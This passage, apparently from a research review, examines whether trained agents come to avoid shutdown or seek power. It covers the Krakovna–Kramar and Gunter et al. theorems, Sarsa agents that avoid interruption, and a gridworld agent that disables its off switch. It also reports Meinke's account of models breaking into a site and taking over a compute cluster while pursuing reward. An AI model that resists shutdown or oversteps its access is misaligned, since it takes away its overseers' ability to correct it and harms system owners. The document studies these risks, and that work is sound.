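*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some similar motivations are about as plausible as reward-seeking, so an AI that appears to seek reward might have a slightly different goal.

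The o3 results show something like retargetability in a real system, because changing which option the model believed the grader rewarded changed its choice. Nobody reshuffled values over a larger set of outcomes, so there was no majority to observe. But a model that pursues whatever its grader rewards is closer to the theorems' agents than Turner's trash collector is. The results also concern agents that represent what they pursue. If modern training tends to produce such agents, the theorems' third condition is more plausible, but only for systems with the kind of internal states the argument was meant to do without.

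Meinke gives an example in which pursuing reward led to something like power-seeking. In an incident involving Hugging Face, models took harmful actions that Meinke thinks they derived from trying to get a high score. Meinke is certain that training had never rewarded breaking into the site or taking over an internal computer cluster. If Meinke is right, the models gained access because they understood how it would be useful, rather than out of a habit that training had reinforced.

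### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the 2022 theorem to trained agents without assuming that the agents pursue reward. They suppose that training gives an agent some goal, which they treat as its own reward function. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end.

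The agent then reaches a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it has never visited. The training data don't constrain the values its goal assigns to those states, so rearranging those values gives a goal that still fits the data.

In this model shutdown pays its reward only once, whereas the agent can keep coming back to other states. Let V be the number of visits it can make to some room, discounting later ones. If shutdown is the best choice, then

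r(off) ≥ V × r(room).

Swapping the rewards for the room and shutdown makes the room worth V × r(off) and shutdown worth r(room). When V is above 1, the room is then worth more. So if there are n such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on.

Suppose a robot has to choose between switching off and settling in one of four new rooms, and γ = 0.9, so V is 10 and settling in a room is worth ten times its reward. The theorem guarantees that, ties aside, at least four fifths of the reward assignments in any orbit favour staying on. If the five rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, all the assignments do, because a single reward of 5 for shutdown is less than the 40 from settling in a room with a reward of 4.

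This depends on an assumption that Krakovna and Kramar state explicitly, that no reward is negative. Subtracting 6 from each of the five rewards leaves their order and the gaps between them unchanged, but the robot now loses something in every room at every step. Even in the least bad room, its total loss is at least 10. Shutdown loses it at most 5, once, so switching off is better under every assignment. When shutdown ends the stream of rewards, the choice depends on whether continuing to run has positive value under the goal, and the training data may not determine that.

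Their other assumptions are also strong. They assume that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly from the training-compatible set, so the doubts about equal weighting apply here too. In CoinRun, for example, counting compatible goals doesn't explain why an agent would learn to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. The theorems also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent cares enough about the future for V to exceed 1.

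Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it trained in. The argument seems to need the reverse as well, that the agent couldn't have reached the new rooms during training. Otherwise, moving a large reward into one of them might make going there better than what the agent actually did, and the reshuffled goal would no longer fit the training data.

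According to *The Veto Variable*, this result assumes compatibility with training instead of optimality, so it is still idealised. The result also assumes representation, because Krakovna and Kramar define a goal as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes. Their agent could lack a concept of power, but it must have concepts of the things it wants.

### Agents that already accept shutdown

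Krakovna and Kramar consider a large change between training and use. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, consider a small one, starting with an agent that doesn't avoid shutdown. Such agents are easy to construct. Gunter et al. mention a 2016 design in which every state has a negative reward except death, which has a reward of 0, so an optimal agent ends its life as soon as it can. That agent has little other use, but their framework covers agents that do some work before eventually shutting down.

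The first result covers policies close to optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within 0.1 of the best possible total reward shuts down within 20 steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy that is within 0.05 of the best total and doesn't "play dead" shuts down within 21 steps on average. Two environments are similar if their states offer similar rewards and lead to similar states, even if one has more states than the other.

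Playing dead means going to a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but has a way out. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 2 per step while it is off, and pressing the switch is its best choice. Someone then adds a standby mode that gives a reward of 2.001 per step and lets the robot wake up. The environment has barely changed, but the best policy now goes into standby and never shuts down. So an arbitrarily small change to the environment can turn an agent that accepts shutdown into one that doesn't, if the change adds a state similar enough to being off.

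The second result is about fixed policies such as a trained language model. The states are numerical representations of the model's input text, the actions are the pieces of text it can produce next, and the policy is the model itself. The output probabilities can change only so fast as the input changes. Gunter and colleagues use this to bound how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as the environment changes. They don't need to assume that the model has a goal, or to assume anything about what it represents.

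A fixed policy has this protection because it doesn't recalculate anything. The near-optimal agent goes into standby because the comparison covers whichever policies are best in the new environment, and a tiny advantage is enough to change which policies are best. But the limit holds only for small changes, and moving the shutdown square in the six-square grid was not small.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the result for near-optimal policies doesn't cover an agent that has learned a goal its developers don't know about. Under their definition, an agent can also resist shutdown for a while, as long as it shuts down later.

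### Learners with no map

To see whether shutdown avoidance can arise without representation, the cleanest subjects are learners that have no model of the environment by construction. A Q-learner is one. Its table says how good each action has turned out to be but not where the action leads. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, keeps the same kind of table but updates it differently:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, b′) − Q(s, a)]

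Here b′ is the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best action it could take.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that this small difference affects how an agent responds to interruption. Suppose a robot can get a reward of 10 by going through a corridor or 7 by taking another route. In the corridor, an operator overrides the robot half the time and makes it stop, which gives a reward of 0. Ignoring discounting, Sarsa learns a value of 5 for the corridor because its updates include the forced stops. It starts to take the other route and so avoids the operator. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the corridor, which is still 10, so it keeps going in. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already "safely interruptible" in this sense and that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

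The Sarsa robot avoids being stopped, yet nothing in its table represents an operator, a stop button or freedom from interference. Learning from reward doesn't inevitably lead to this avoidance; Q-learning is a counterexample. Gunter and colleagues explain that the approach works by treating an interruption as a change in the agent's own action rather than something the environment does to it.

Q-learning loses its advantage if the interruption is part of the environment, as in the off-switch test of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. On the way to its goal, the agent has to cross a square where, half the time, it gets stuck until the episode ends. It can prevent this by making a short detour to press a button. Suppose reaching the goal earns 50, each step subtracts 1, and the detour adds four steps. Ignoring the steps on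 the ordinary route, pressing the button earns 46, while going straight earns about 25 on average. A Q-learning or Sarsa agent that estimates these totals accurately will press the button.

This is probably the simplest example of a trained agent that disables its own off switch without representing it. The behaviour depends on experience. The agent has to get stuck many times before its table reflects the lost reward, and it can do that only because each episode ends and a new one begins. The table has no entry for a kind of switch the agent has never encountered, and the agent could not learn from a switch that turned it off permanently the first time.

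*The Veto Variable* reports that researchers have measured power-seeking incentives in gridworlds. For this claim it relies on POWERplay, a 2022 software toolkit from Edouard Harris at Gladstone AI that calculates POWER for the states of small environments, including some with several agents. A state's POWER doesn't show that a trained agent will go there or what such an agent represents. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

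### Plans inside model-free agents

Researchers call an algorithm "model-free" if it doesn't explicitly learn or use a model of the effects of actions. This guarantees that an agent that only stores its values in a table has no such model, but a neural network trained this way could still learn one. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, includes the question of how much reinforcement learning agents model their environment, as opposed to being just bundles of learned heuristics.

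In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues answered this for one agent, which had learned to play Sokoban by model-free training. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers trained simple classifiers that could predict, from the network's internal activity, which way the agent would later move through each square and push the boxes, so the activity encoded the agent's plans. When they altered the activity to encode a different plan, they could steer the agent towards it. The plans therefore guided the agent's behaviour, so the network represented them and didn't merely encode them.

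*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) reports something similar in a less artificial setting. The researchers trained model-free agents to look for food and survive in arenas that changed from one run to the next. The agents developed organised ways of exploring, a memory for several features of food patches, and implicit planning for the future. The researchers needed methods from neuroscience to find these, because the agents' scores alone would not have revealed them.

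Neither group found a concept of power. The Sokoban plans concerned boxes and squares, and the foragers' memories concerned food. But a forager that remembers where the food is and plans to return represents a resource and acts to get it, which is far more than the Sarsa table does. So we can't infer from the training method that an agent like this seeks resources without representing them.

Language models are even harder to use as evidence because they learn about shutdown, power and AI from their training text. If one avoids shutdown in a test, we can't tell whether it would have done so without those concepts.
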